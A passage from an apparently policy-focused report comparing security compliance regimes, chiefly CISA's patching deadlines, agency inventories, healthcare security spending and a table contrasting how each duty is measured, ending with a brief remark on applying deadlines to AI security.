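At one large agency, only 1% of the flaws needed fixing within three days and over 60% could wait for an upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official quoted in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, expects agencies to manage the three-day deadline despite recent staff cuts. But the law firm Wiley, in its alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that the guidance doesn't deal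 with flaws that have no fix yet.

CISA answers the last three questions for every flaw, but each agency must answer the first itself, and it needs an inventory to do so. The directive therefore requires agencies to continuously identify and tag their exposed systems, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Agencies must also confirm their internet addresses to CISA every quarter (CISA, 2026).

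Staff need this inventory to work out their deadlines, so it has a daily use that the AI inventories lack. But agencies also have a reason to tag a public server as internal, because doing so may give them more time to fix it. CISA's scans can catch this if the server's address is on the agency's quarterly list. Otherwise, CISA may need a wider scan of the internet, like Bitsight's, to notice the server.

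Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new timelines, so there are no results yet. CISA was already setting short deadlines in the autumn. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported on Tuesday 27 October that agencies had until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. FedRAMP (2026), the government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is requiring its providers to adopt matching rules by the same December date. Researchers could later compare these providers with similar companies that don't sell to the government.

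### Spending under pressure

The patching directive requires a result, but regulators can also push organisations to spend more on security. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) studied 2,386 American healthcare organisations. Investing before a breach was associated with fewer later failures, but it was less effective when prompted by outside pressure, such as regulation, than when it was voluntary.

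One explanation is that a hospital buying software to satisfy a regulator picks whatever the regulator will accept, while a hospital acting on its own picks what it needs and learns from using it. Another is that the hospitals that needed pressure were already less careful, and would have got less out of the same software even if they had bought it voluntarily. The Israeli survey has a similar difficulty.

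Regulation can still help under either explanation, because a forced investment that does half as much good as a voluntary one is better than no investment. But the finding suggests that a regulator should be wary of counting purchases. A hospital can buy a scanner and ignore its warnings, and the regulator is more likely to notice if it measures how many flaws remain open after two weeks.

### What went with compliance

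These cases differ in who can test the duty and what happens after a bad result:

| | Can an outsider test it? | Who measures? | Deadline | After a bad result | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI inventories | Hardly, without access to the agency | OMB reviews the fields; GAO audits some agencies | Yearly | GAO recommends changes | 5 of 20 agencies gave comprehensive data |
| EU supplier register | Partly: empty fields but not missing suppliers | European authorities, automatically | Yearly | Firms receive a list of errors | 6.5% passed every check in the trial |
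| US bank model inventories | No, but examiners have access | Examiners | None common to all banks | Examiners press the bank to correct it | Confidential |
| Patching directive of 2021 | Yes, for flaws visible from the internet | CISA and private scanners | Usually three weeks from spring 2022 | The flaw stays on the agency's report | About 15 points more flaws fixed on time |

Neither the AI inventories nor the patching directive carried penalties, so penalties can't explain the differences between the two federal cases. The patching directive set a specific task and a deadline, and a scanner could detect whether the agency had done the work. An official who left a flaw open could expect it to appear in the next report. By contrast, the SBA went four years without a public AI inventory before GAO wrote about it.

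The European trial suggests that sending bad data back to be corrected also helps, though only one set of results has been published, which is too few to say how much. GAO did this by hand for the IRS. Software can return a list of errors within days, so the person who filled in the form can correct it while they still remember the facts.

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these features from one another or from the difficulty of the task. Installing an update is simpler than finding every AI tool in a tax agency, so agencies might have done better at patching under any rules. The federal inventories might also have been worse, or might not exist, if Congress had made them voluntary.

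Parts of AI security would suit the patching approach. The server that runs the retailer's complaint sorter needs updates like any other, and an outsider can test whether the retailer has cancelled a stolen API key within a day. The approach suits prompt injection less well, because there is no complete fix to install by a deadline. A regulator could instead set a deadline for removing an agent's access to data it doesn't need, but someone would have to inspect the company to check that this had been done.
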